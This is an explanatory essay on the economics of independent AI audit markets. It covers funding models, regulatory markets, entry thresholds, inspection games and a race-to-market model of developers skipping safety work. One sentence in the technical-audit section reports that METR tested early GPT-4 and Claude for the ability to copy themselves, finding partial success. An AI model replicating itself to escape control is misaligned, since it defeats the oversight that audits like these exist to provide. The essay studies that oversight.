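# Incentives for third-party AI auditors to enter the market and for firms to comply with audits

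## What an AI audit market is and why it may fail to form

An AI audit checks an AI system, or the company that builds it, against a standard of safety, security or fairness. Companies do much of this checking themselves. A third-party auditor is an organisation independent of both the developer and the government. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for relying on such auditors because companies that audit themselves have a poor record in other industries, and governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the auditing.

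An audit market has three parties. The developer has a system to sell and knows more about it than anyone else. The auditor sells an examination of that system. The government decides what an audit has to establish, and it may also license auditors, pay for audits, or require developers to hire auditors.

The market is still small. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models, including staff at government institutes. METR, a well-known non-profit evaluator, had between 21 and 50 staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Most of the work also depends on developers' goodwill, since companies grant access to unreleased models voluntarily, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't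 keep up* (2026). One interviewee in the article blamed this dependence for short testing windows and limited access.

### Who pays the auditor

Most funding for AI audits today comes from developers and philanthropists. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares audits that the developer pays for with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could take the same securities to another. An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An evaluator funded by donations doesn't have that reason, but it has a related one, because it still needs the developer's permission to access the model.

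A government can use taxes to fund an agency that does the audits or to pay private auditors it appoints. Appointment by a public body reduces conflicts of interest, according to *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), but the extra bureaucracy may cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Under a levy, developers pay into a common fund and someone else picks the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory levy and cite American drug companies, whose fees have helped fund the official review of their clinical trials since a 1992 law. Members' fees can also fund industry bodies; *Auditing large language models* (2023) gives the British Safety Council as an example.

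Brundage and colleagues add insurers to the list, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. They decline to recommend any of these models because they consider the evidence thin. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) does cite some evidence from environmental auditing, a two-year randomised trial in which auditors were more accurate when paid from a common pool than when paid by the firm they audited.

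### Checking procedures and testing systems

The word "audit" covers work of very different depth. Four British regulators, writing as the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in *Auditing algorithms* (2022), described a range that runs from checking governance documents, through testing a system's outputs, to inspecting its inner workings. Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Both eyes open*, divide the field in a similar way. A governance audit checks that a company follows certain procedures and principles. An empirical audit measures what a system does to its users and to society once it is in service. A technical audit looks for the ways in which a system can fail, as METR did when it tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could carry out a plan to copy themselves. (They could not, though they managed many of the steps.)

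Governance audits are the most common kind in regulation, but Bova and colleagues note that only technical audits give direct evidence of what a system does. A governance audit needs documents and people to read them. Technical audits cost far more because they need computing power and staff whose skills developers also want.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public project spent about $40,000 on computing to run nine models once through nine sets of tasks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps on their own. A single run can mislead, and in one well-known test, performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Repeating the whole project eight times would cost roughly $320,000. Researchers can shrink older question-and-answer tests a hundredfold or more without changing how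 models rank, but they can shrink agent tests by a factor of about 3.5 at best, because each task is a long run with its own element of chance. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, put the cost of evaluating AI capabilities thoroughly at millions of dollars a year.

The expense also recurs. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version the auditor examined, so a model would need to be examined again after each update.

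Good auditors can enter the market despite high costs if customers will pay more for better work, but customers may be unable to recognise it. The British regulators found that, outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, auditors could enter the market with no assurance of their quality and no agreed standard to work to. If certificates look the same whoever issues them, an auditor that skips the expensive tests can charge the same fee as one that runs them and keep the money it saves.

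### The regulatory markets proposal

One influential plan would create the market by law. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released in December 2019, proposed that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from private suppliers. A journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), followed. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the developers that such a market would regulate.

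Under the scheme, a government sets a required outcome, which may be a number, such as a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars, or a principle. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose among several and switch, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. The government keeps checking results and can suspend or revoke a licence. Licensing is supposed to stop regulators from competing on leniency. It also distinguishes the scheme from self-regulation, in which the industry itself decides what counts as good enough.

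A private regulator in this sense may do more than an auditor can, such as write rules, collect fines or build technology that changes how a client's system behaves, but the same economic idea applies to auditors. Requiring firms to buy audits creates demand, which should draw investors and engineers into inventing better tests. Hadfield and Clark use the example of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, to keep models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, and a group of experts would judge which companies' methods justify high confidence. Hadfield and Clark expect that non-profit testers would then either raise much larger donations or become start-ups.

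The paper describes several ways this could go wrong. If only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI, there may not be enough business to support several competing regulators. A regulator that wants to keep its clients may help them cheat. Governments may also neglect their own role, as the paper says they did with credit rating agencies before 2008 and with American aviation oversight before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Rare disasters add a further difficulty. A government can count car accidents, but it cannot wait for biological attacks to find out which red-teaming company was careless. The experts in that example would therefore have to judge methods more than results, and the licence's reliability would depend on their judgement.

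American states have since enacted parts of such a scheme separately. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, while California will approve verifiers but not require developers to hire them.

### Taking part and complying

A plan for an AI audit market has to achieve both participation and compliance, and achieving one does not ensure the other. Participation means that auditors choose to offer audits or that firms choose to join a voluntary scheme. Compliance means that a firm does what the standard requires, which it may fail to do even if it undergoes an audit.

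Suppose a voluntary audit scheme is open to ten developers. If its auditor tests rigorously, the four most careful firms join and pass, and the other six stay away. Every firm in the scheme complies, but most of the danger comes from the firms outside it. If the auditor instead only reads policy documents, all ten firms join and receive certificates without changing what they do.

An audit market may also fail to form because there are too few auditors. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent external evaluation, but Brundage and colleagues point out that this applies only to the extent that signatories can find qualified assessors. A developer can therefore comply with the code without an audit if no competent auditor enters the market.

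Much of the modelling of incentives focuses on compliance and assumes participation. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) models the two as separate decisions. Players first accept or refuse an agreement to cooperate, then choose how to act, and one strategy is to sign the agreement and then break it.

### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Each player receives a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for them. Suppose two developers race to bring a product to market, and each can develop it safely or cut corners. An auditor catches unsafe conduct with some probability, called the detection rate, and any firm caught pays a fine equal to everything it gained. The figures below are invented for illustration.

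| A developer's own conduct | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 6 | 0 |
| Unsafe, no audit | 10 | 2 |
| Unsafe, detection rate 45% | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| Unsafe, detection rate 60% | 4 | 0.8 |

Without an audit, a firm earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 6 if the rival is safe, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival cuts corners. Both firms therefore cut corners and earn 2 each, although each would earn 6 if both were safe. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating although all would be better off if all cooperated. Both firms cutting corners is also a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

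With a detection rate of 45%, a firm facing a safe rival gets 6 by staying safe and 5.5 by cutting corners, so mutual safety is now an equilibrium. Mutual corner-cutting also remains one, because a firm that turns safe alone gets 0 instead of 1.1. Both are still equilibria at 60%. We can't predict from Nash equilibrium alone which one the firms will end up in.

### Copying, invasion and the long run

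Evolutionary game theory addresses that problem by modeling how strategies spread when players copy those who earn more. Bova and colleagues argue that it suits AI because auditors and companies are unsure what new technologies are worth or how hard they are to evaluate, so they will tend to experiment and to imitate whoever does well.

In the usual version, one player at a time compares itself with a randomly chosen peer and switches to the peer's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi function:

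p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (peer's payoff − own payoff)))

β measures how strongly payoffs drive imitation. If β is 0, the player has a 50% chance of copying the peer, whatever their payoffs. If the peer earns 4 points more, the probability of copying is about 60% when β is 0.1 and about 98% when β is 1. Players therefore tend to switch to the strategy that earns more, but they sometimes switch to the one that earns less.

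If one of fifty unsafe developers tries safety when the detection rate is 60%, it earns 0 while the others earn 0.8, so safety will probably die out. A lone unsafe firm among safe ones also earns less than the others, 4 against 6. Each strategy is therefore evolutionarily stable, meaning that when nearly all firms use it, a rare firm using the other strategy earns less than they do.

Resisting invasion on average does not mean resisting it for ever, because copying is partly random, and a run of luck can carry the newcomers past a tipping point beyond which they earn more than the residents. At a detection rate of 60%, safe firms overtake once they make up about 29% of the population. At 45% they need about 69%. The strategy with the easier path to takeover is risk-dominant. In a large population, safety is risk-dominant if

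(safe against safe) + (safe against unsafe) > (unsafe against safe) + (unsafe against unsafe)

where each bracket stands for the payoff of the strategy named first. At 60% the sums are 6 and 4.8, and safety wins. At 45% they are 6 and 6.6, and it loses. In this example an audit has to catch more than 40% of unsafe conduct to make mutual safety an equilibrium at all, and more than 50% to make it the risk-dominant one.

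The last step turns this into a forecast. If experiments are rare, the population is nearly always uniform, either all safe or all unsafe, and now and then it flips. The probability that one newcomer's strategy takes over completely, its fixation probability, gives the rate of flipping in each direction, and the two rates together give the share of time that the population spends in each state over the long run. With two strategies and N firms, the ratio of time spent safe to time spent unsafe is

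e^(β × [(N − 2)(SS − UU) + N(SU − US)] / 2)

where SU is the payoff of a safe firm against an unsafe one, and so on. For fifty firms and β = 0.1, the population is safe practically none of the time without audits, 12% of the time at a detection rate of 45%, and 92% at 60%. The fifteen points of detection between the last two figures decide almost everything.

The 92% figure depends on the assumption that there are fifty firms. With ten, it falls to 52% because chance has a larger effect in a small group. The number of companies at the frontier of AI is closer to ten than to fifty.

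### Adding the auditor

So far we have treated the detection rate as fixed. In reality, an auditor chooses it by deciding whether to buy good tools, and developers can respond to what they see. We can use backward induction to solve games in which players move in turn. We first work out what the last mover will do in each situation, then what the earlier mover will choose, anticipating that response.

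Suppose that good tools have a detection rate of 60% and a paper check has a rate of 0. The auditor chooses between them first, and developers then respond. Going by the long-run shares, developers will mostly be safe if they face the tools and unsafe if they face the paper check. Suppose also that the auditor earns −1 with the tools and 0 without them, the values that Bova and colleagues use for the case without any government incentive. The auditor knows how developers will respond, but it picks the paper check because making the industry safe adds nothing to its own income.

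In the example, the tools would have raised each pair of developers' joint earnings from 4 to 12, at an extra cost to the auditor of 1. No single developer has a reason to cover that cost, because each does best when an effective audit restrains only its rival. Raising fees for every auditor does not help either if the payer cannot tell who bought the tools. The increase adds the same amount to the −1 an auditor earns with the tools and the 0 it earns with a paper check, so the paper check still pays better.

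## When entering the market pays: expected profit, fixed costs and outside options

A team that is thinking of becoming an AI auditor will compare what the business would earn with what its members could earn elsewhere. Economists call the second figure the outside option. The participation constraint is the condition that the first figure must be at least as large as the second. For an auditor it looks like this:

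n × (f + s − c) − F − L ≥ w

The team expects to sell n audits a year at a fee f each, with a government subsidy s per audit. Each audit costs c, mostly for computing and testers' hours. F is the fixed costs, such as secure offices and testing software, which don't depend on the number of audits. L is the expected liability, the probability of a successful claim against the auditor times the size of the claim, and w is the outside option.

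Rearranging the condition gives the smallest number of audits that can keep an auditor in business:

n ≥ (F + L + w) / (f + s − c)

Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, call the equivalent figure for shops and professional practices an entry threshold. They calculate it by dividing fixed costs by the profit on each customer. A doctor's fixed costs can include the value of the doctor's own time, so the formula also accounts for the outside option.

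### How many auditors six developers can support

The figures in this example are invented. Six frontier developers each buy four audits a year, and the auditors in the market share the 24 audits equally. For each audit, an auditor receives a $900,000 fee and $100,000 from the government and spends $400,000, which leaves $600,000. An auditor also has fixed costs of $2 million a year and a 1% yearly risk of a $50 million claim, so its expected liability is $500,000 a year. Its five founders live on the profits and could each earn $400,000 elsewhere, so their outside option is $2 million.

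| Auditors in the market | Audits each | Yearly earnings of each | Enough to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | $11.9 million | Yes |
| 2 | 12 | $4.7 million | Yes |
| 3 | 8 | $2.3 million | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | $1.1 million | No |

The threshold is 7.5 audits a year, so the market supports three auditors. If a fourth entered, all four would earn less than their outside option until one left. The team with the best offers elsewhere would probably leave first, and it may well be the best auditor.

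Small changes can have large effects in a market this size. If one developer stops buying audits, demand falls by a sixth and three auditors would earn only $1.5 million each, so one of the three leaves. One would also leave if a rival employer offered each founder $500,000 instead of $400,000, because the outside option would rise to $2.5 million while three auditors would still earn only $2.3 million each.

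Subsidies also attract new auditors only when they reach certain thresholds. Another $100,000 per audit would cost the government $2.4 million a year and attract no one, because a fourth auditor needs an extra $150,000 per audit to break even. If only one developer bought audits, no auditor would enter the market, since four audits a year are too few to break even.

The example assumes the fee stays the same however many auditors compete, which is optimistic. A fee cut of about $38,000 would be enough to drive out the third auditor. Bresnahan and Reiss studied how competition affects profits in 202 isolated American towns, using the number of doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in each. Depending on how they specified the model, a town needed three to five times as many people to support two doctors as to support one. This is probably because competition from the second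 doctor reduces the profit per patient, although the data can't rule out higher costs for later entrants. Most of the effect of competition came with the second and third firms. Tyre prices then levelled off at about $52 in towns with four or five dealers, still above the roughly $46 charged in a large urban market.

Three auditors may be too many. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* that free entry often brings in too many firms, because a new firm profits from the customers it takes from others while society gains nothing from the transfer. In one of their examples, seven firms enter when three would be best. The third auditor in the invented market takes four audits from each of the other two, adds none to the total, and spends another $2 million on offices and software.

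Two of their qualifications matter for AI. First, a newcomer that offers something different creates value it can't fully charge for, so there may be too few firms when variety is useful. For example, a third auditor whose methods find failures that the other two miss would be worth having even if its entry didn't increase the total number of audits sold. Second, because the number of firms must be a whole number, entry can fall short of the best number when firms sell the same product. The shortfall is at most one firm, but it can leave the market with no firms at all.

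### What auditors could earn elsewhere

People who can audit a frontier model can usually do several other jobs, most obviously working for a developer. Because auditors and developers want the same skills, Bova and colleagues ask whether developers' staff will leave to found audit companies, and whether those companies could avoid being bought by developers. The hope of a buyout may persuade founders to enter the market, but an auditor owned by a developer is no longer a third party.

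A team that can find flaws can also sell advice on how to fix them, often to the same developers. If the rules forbid auditors from advising the companies they audit, entering the market means giving up that income. A strict independence rule therefore raises the value of the outside option, and audit fees must be higher to attract entrants.

Computer security work draws on similar skills and has far more than six potential clients, so losing one matters less. Grant-funded research may pay less, but it lets people choose their questions and publish the answers, with little risk of a lawsuit.

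Some people will accept less pay for work they believe in. If each founder in the example valued the mission at $100,000 a year, the team would stay for $1.5 million instead of $2 million.

The outside option also affects how an auditor behaves after entering. *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk* (Kecht and Schneider, 2026) starts from the observation that the threat of dismissal depends on what other jobs a worker could get. Similarly, the threat of losing a licence depends on what an audit team could earn without it. Losing the licence costs a team $2.7 million a year when there are two auditors in the market, but only $300,000 when there are three, measured as the difference between its earnings and its outside option. A government that wants the threat of revocation to be strong may therefore prefer fewer auditors than the market could support.

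### Why a uniform fee attracts weak auditors

AI companies and security firms pay for largely the same skills that make a good auditor, so the most capable teams tend to have the best alternatives. A fee that is the same for everyone therefore appeals most to the teams with the worst alternatives. Economists call this adverse selection, where the buyer can't tell good sellers from bad ones and the terms on offer attract the bad ones.

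Higher audit fees don't necessarily attract better auditors. Suppose that the founders of a strong team could each earn $600,000 elsewhere and those of a weak team $200,000, and that the teams' costs are otherwise the same. A strong team will enter the market for $3 million a year and a weak team for $1 million. Four weak teams enter, and each earns $1.1 million. If the fee then rises by $400,000 per audit, two more weak teams enter and each of the six earns $1.5 million. The developers pay $9.6 million more a year, but no strong team enters because $1.5 million is still only half of what it requires.

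If a licensing body could recognise skill and admitted only three strong teams, a rise of about $88,000 per audit would be enough to persuade them to enter the market, and would cost the developers $2.1 million a year. The saving depends entirely on the licensing body's ability to judge auditors.

Liability can make the selection of entrants worse. A 1% annual risk of a $50 million claim costs a well-funded auditor $500,000 a year on average. An auditor with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the same risk costs it $10,000 a year. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap if insurers charged careless auditors more.

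The closest studied parallel is banking. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2013) models people of differing ability who choose between becoming bankers and becoming regulators. When regulatory work has rewards of its own, such as public service or training, bankers are on average more skilled than regulators. In a boom, banks draw the best people away from regulation, and misbehaviour increases. In a version of the model that follows careers over time, young regulators learn on the job and the best later move to banking.

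Data on regulators' careers partly support this. Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, reported that more workers moved into American banking regulation when the economy was doing badly. The researchers suggested that people treat regulatory work as a kind of schooling. The data did not fit the popular suspicion that regulators go easy on banks in return for jobs. Private auditors can raise pay faster than government regulators can, but they face the same timing problem, because an AI boom increases the need for audits and also raises what auditors could earn elsewhere.

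### Waiting for a mandate

The entry condition depends on how many audits an auditor expects to sell, and in a young market that number may depend on a law that hasn't passed yet. If entry requires spending that the auditor can't recover, this uncertainty can delay entry even when it is likely to pay off.

In another invented case, building testing tools takes a year and costs $4 million, and the tools have no other use. Legislators will vote at the end of that year on whether to make audits compulsory. If they vote yes, an auditor that has already built the tools earns $2 million a year above its outside option for five years. If they vote no, it earns nothing. An auditor that waits for the vote before building misses the first year's business but never pays for useless tools.

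With a 50% chance of a yes vote, building now is worth 0.5 × $10 million − $4 million, or $1 million on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 × ($8 million − $4 million), or $2 million, so the auditor will wait. It would build early only if it put the chance of a yes vote above two-thirds. If it had to decide now or never, a chance above 40% would be enough.

An announced mandate therefore helps only if auditors believe it. If an announcement raises their estimate from 45% to 60%, they will still wait. If they all wait, the law takes effect with no auditor ready, and the government will be tempted to postpone the deadline or accept paper checks. Auditors who foresee this have another reason to doubt the mandate. Hadfield and Clark rely on compulsory purchase to attract investment in new tests, so their plan needs a deadline that investors expect the government to keep.

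The government could share the risk instead. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, a promise to refund half the cost of the tools if it fails would make building now as attractive as waiting. The government would pay nothing if the law passed. Licences in several countries would also make an auditor less dependent on any one legislature, and Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to operate globally in this way. But if governments accept one another's audits, the same six developers may buy no more audits than before.

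### Letting enforcers keep the fine

In the examples so far, an auditor earns the same whatever it finds. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that for law enforcement in general, private firms could investigate and prosecute offences, keep the fines, and reimburse the defendant's legal costs if they lost. Their main argument was that this would discourage bribery. An inspector on a fixed salary gains nothing from a $1 million fine and might take $100,000 to overlook the offence. An enforcer who keeps the whole fine would want at least $1 million, so the offender would gain nothing by paying a bribe.

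England relied on profit-seeking private enforcers for much of its law for centuries and abandoned the system during the nineteenth century, according to *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974). The paper argues that such enforcers would enforce the law too much. A guaranteed $10 million fine and a one-in-ten chance of a $100 million fine have the same expected cost to an offender, but the second is cheaper for society because it needs far less detective work. A public agency can set the high fine and keep the detection rate low. If private enforcers keep the fines, however, a $100 million fine draws more of them in until the last one just breaks even, and society pays for more detection than it needs. A tax on enforcers' income would discourage some of them, but they would again receive less than offenders pay, which leaves room for bribes.

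*Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky 1979) showed that private enforcers may also enforce too little. In the paper's example, put here in dollars, firms can gain anything from nothing to $100 million by breaking a rule, with every amount equally likely. The fine is $100 million, which is all a firm owns. Each percentage point added to the chance of detection costs $250,000 per firm. A firm breaks the rule if its gain exceeds the expected fine.

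At a detection rate of 75%, a quarter of firms still break the rule. Enforcers collect an average of $18.75 million in fines per firm and spend the same amount, so competing enforcers have no reason to raise the rate further. At 100%, no firm would break the rule or pay a fine, but enforcement would still cost $25 million per firm. A single enforcer with no competitors stops at 37.5%, where its profit is largest.

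| Harm from each violation | Best detection rate for society | Competing enforcers | Single enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 55% | 75% | 37.5% |
| $100 million | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| $125 million or more | 100% | 75% | 37.5% |

The "best" rate here weighs the harm against the cost of detection and the gains that firms give up. In the first row, competing enforcers do more than is best for society, which is the excess that Landes and Posner describe. The last row is more relevant to frontier AI if the harm from an unsafe system could exceed everything its developer owns. In that case, a fine large enough to deter leaves enforcers too little to collect. Polinsky concludes that when the harm is large enough, public enforcement is better even if it costs much more than private enforcement.

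A government could pay enforcers a bounty larger than the fine. If enforcers compete, this can get close to the best detection rate, but the bounty needed rises steeply. In Polinsky's example, it is $250 million per violator for 90% detection and $2.5 billion for 99%. A single enforcer never goes above 50% detection, whatever the bounty, because stricter enforcement beyond that point leaves it with fewer violators to catch. The only auditor examining a developer is in much the same position.

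The number of catches is also a poor measure of how hard an enforcer is working. In the same example, detection rates of 25% and 75% both catch 18.75% of all firms, because three-quarters of firms break the rule at the lower rate and only a quarter do at the higher one. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, show that an authority which sees only the catches can't induce an ordinary enforcer to choose the higher rate, since the lower one earns the same reward for less effort. Larger fines can even reduce deterrence, because they leave fewer violators for a strict enforcer to catch. Enforcers who care strongly about preventing violations monitor intensively without a bounty. A larger bounty makes them monitor less, because it gives them a reason to let some violations happen. A bounty could therefore do harm if it went to a non-profit evaluator that was already strict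 out of conviction.

Paying enforcers for each offence they catch can also corrupt them. Landes and Posner list several ways enforcers could earn more, including inventing an offence, encouraging one, or waiting until a crime is complete because the penalty is then higher. They doubted that private enforcers would do these things more often than public ones. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, add that a reward above the fine makes it profitable to pay people to commit offences, while a reward below the fine encourages offenders to bribe enforcers afterwards. Competition prevents bribery only when several enforcers know about the offence, since the offender would have to bribe them all. Garoupa and Klerman find this pattern in English history between 1200 and 1900. An auditor with private access to an unreleased model may be the only outsider who knows about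 a flaw, in which case rival auditors wouldn't prevent a bribe.

Moving the work to a public agency does not remove these incentives if the agency is funded by fines. Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue that American public enforcers who are allowed to keep some of the proceeds behave much like private ones. They bring more cases and seek money rather than court orders that would stop the conduct. Agencies that must hand over the money may still seek large sums for the sake of their reputation.

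Polinsky also considers paying enforcers for their detection rate, which would solve the problem in principle. But the government usually can't verify that rate when offenders can hide what they do, as in price fixing. AI audits may be a partial exception, because a government could plant a flaw in a test model, give the model to several auditors and see which ones find it. An auditor could then earn its fee by showing that it can detect unsafe conduct, even in a year when every developer is safe. The test would only measure how well auditors find the kinds of flaw the government knows how to plant.

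## When complying pays: inspection games and the race to market

A firm that cares only about money, like those in Polinsky's example, complies with a safety rule when

probability of detection × penalty > gain from violating

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a set of safety tests but faces a $40 million penalty if it is caught. It will run the tests if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 25%. The penalty can include a delayed launch or lost customers as well as a fine, but it can't exceed what the firm has to lose.

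This rule assumes that the probability of detection stays the same whatever the firm does. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Police patrol more when drivers speed, and inspectors, who have their own costs and aims, also respond to what firms do.

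### The inspection game

In the inspection game, a firm decides whether to violate a rule and an inspector decides whether to inspect, each without knowing the other's choice. The inspector bears the cost of an inspection and earns a reward if it finds a violation. If an AI auditor visits every client anyway, "inspecting" can mean running the expensive tests instead of only reading documents.

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the firm always complies, the inspector saves money by not inspecting. The firm then gains by violating, so inspection becomes worthwhile and the firm complies again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random with particular probabilities. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives a short derivation, where x is the probability that the firm violates and y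 is the probability that the inspector inspects.

The firm earns (gain − y × penalty) by violating and 0 by complying. It will randomise only if the two are equal, so

y = gain / penalty

The inspector earns (x × reward − cost) by inspecting and 0 by staying away. It too will randomise only if the two are equal, so

x = cost of inspection / reward for a catch

The violation rate does not depend on the penalty. Suppose an inspection costs $1 million, catching a violation earns the inspector $5 million, and the developer's gain and penalty are the same as before.

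| Change | Violation rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% |
| Penalty doubled to $80 million | 20% | 12.5% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to $10 million | 10% | 25% |
| Cost of inspection halved | 10% | 25% |
| Inspections find only 60% of violations | 33% | 42% |

A larger penalty makes firms more careful at first. Inspectors then find fewer violations and inspect less, so firms violate more until inspection is just worth its cost again. Tsebelis shows that rewards for compliance work the same way, so a subsidy for careful developers would also reduce inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged. To reduce violations, he advises changing the inspector's payoffs. Large penalties still save money, since the second row of the table has the same violation rate as the first with half the inspections.

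The result holds only if the penalty already exceeds the gain. If the penalty were $8 million, every firm would violate, and raising it to $40 million would cut the violation rate to 20%. The inspector must also be free to inspect less when firms comply. If a law fixes which tests an auditor has to run, and someone checks that the auditor runs them, the detection probability no longer falls when firms comply. The one-firm rule then applies again, and larger penalties deter violations.

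Tsebelis offers thin evidence from actual crime. He cites a 1978 review for the American National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter. This finding fits the theory, but it also fits a real deterrent effect that the studies were too weak to detect.

*Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version of the game in which the inspector moves first, and finds that stronger incentives for the inspector can raise the number of violations. The example above shows one way this could happen. If the inspector announces an inspection rate just over 25% and keeps to it, every firm complies, and the inspector spends about $250,000 per firm and catches nobody. If it announces a rate just under 25%, every firm violates and the inspector makes about $1 million per firm. An inspector whose income depends on catching violations will prefer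 the lower rate.

### How the game behaves over time

Ishikawa and Fontanari find that when firms and inspectors in very large populations copy whoever earns more, the rates of violation and inspection cycle around the mixed equilibrium indefinitely. The average rates over a cycle equal the equilibrium rates, so the average violation rate still doesn't depend on the penalty.

In smaller populations, chance can end the cycle by wiping out one of the strategies. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 potential offenders and 100 inspectors. Crime nearly always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the outcome depended on the starting point rather than the penalty. If crime began below the rate at which inspection is worthwhile, all the inspectors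 stopped inspecting and crime took over.

These endings are final only because players in the simulation never try a strategy that nobody else is using. Real auditors could start testing again after a scandal, but a quiet early period could plausibly lead them to abandon tools they will need later.

Location can also break the cycle. Salomão and Rocha (2018), in *Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance in a Spatial Evolutionary Game Model*, placed 10,000 firms and 10,000 environmental auditors on a grid where each dealt only with its neighbours. At the start, 95% of firms polluted and only a strip containing 5% of the auditors inspected. The outcome depended on the cost of inspection, measured against the highest cost at which inspecting a polluter is worthwhile:

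- At 5% to 55% of that maximum, every simulation ended with all auditors inspecting and all firms complying.
- At 75%, 31 of 50 simulations cycled indefinitely, and at 90% all of them did.
- At 99%, all auditors ended up inspecting and all firms polluting.

When costs were low, inspection spread across the grid faster than compliance. Auditors surrounded by compliant firms would have earned more by stopping, but all their neighbouring auditors were inspecting too, so they had no one to copy. Frontier AI developers are few and watch one another closely wherever they are, so the version without a grid, which cycles at all of these costs, is probably the better guide to their behaviour.

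*Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (Polyak and Zdyrski, 2026) fits a similar model to the American drug industry from 2010 to 2024. In the model, the behavior of firms and regulators cycles, with compliance moving between about 65% and 99% around a central rate of 90%. The model also includes red tape, which makes each inspection costly for firms that comply. Above a certain level of red tape, compliance doesn't pay even if every regulator is active, and only public scrutiny can sustain it. At a slightly higher level, compliance collapses altogether. The paper's index of red tape passed both levels between 2016 and 2020, while its compliance index fell from 0.85 to 0.60.

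The fit is weak evidence for the theory. Polyak and Zdyrski estimated eight payoffs from observations in eight years, and one cycle in the fitted model lasts about a century. The 90% figure comes from the regulators' cost and benefit, both of which landed on limits the researchers had set. The point about red tape doesn't depend on the data, because an audit that burdens careful firms as much as it threatens careless ones gives firms no reason to be careful.

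### The race to market

So far we have assumed that the gain from violating is a fixed sum. For an AI developer, the gain depends on its rivals, because skipping safety work may decide who reaches the market first. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this as a race between two developers for a prize, such as dominance of a new market. A safe developer needs W rounds of work to finish. An unsafe one works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds, but it risks losing everything it has earned in a disaster. If both developers finish together, they split the prize.

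Payoffs are averages per round, and V is the prize divided by W. An unsafe winner collects the same prize in fewer rounds, so it earns s × V per round if it avoids disaster. Developers also earn revenue and pay for safety each round, but these amounts hardly matter if the prize is large enough.

| A developer's own conduct | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
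| Safe | V/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − risk) × sV | (1 − risk) × sV/2 |

The developers are jointly better off safe if two safe ones earn more than two unsafe ones:

V/2 > (1 − risk) × sV/2

Dividing both sides by V/2 gives 1 > (1 − risk) × s, or

risk > 1 − 1/s

Copying favours safety under a stricter condition. Safety is risk-dominant if the safe row of the table adds up to more than the unsafe row:

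V/2 + 0 > (1 − risk) × sV + (1 − risk) × sV/2

The right-hand side is three halves of (1 − risk) × sV, so this simplifies to 1 > 3 × (1 − risk) × s, or

risk > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers do better by racing. The dilemma zone is between the thresholds, where developers would be better off if they all acted safely, but copying leads them to cut corners. Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make developers act safely.

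Bova and colleagues, who build their auditing model on this one, give the two conditions as p > 1/s and p > 1/(3s), where p is one minus the risk. Both inequalities should be reversed. As printed, they imply that developers act safely when disaster is unlikely and recklessly when it is likely, which contradicts the paper's text and figures.

The lower threshold reflects only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also harms the public, society may want safety at risks well below 33%. Han and colleagues also consider a disaster that wipes out the safe rival's earnings. This leaves both thresholds unchanged when the prize is large, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one would earn almost nothing anyway.

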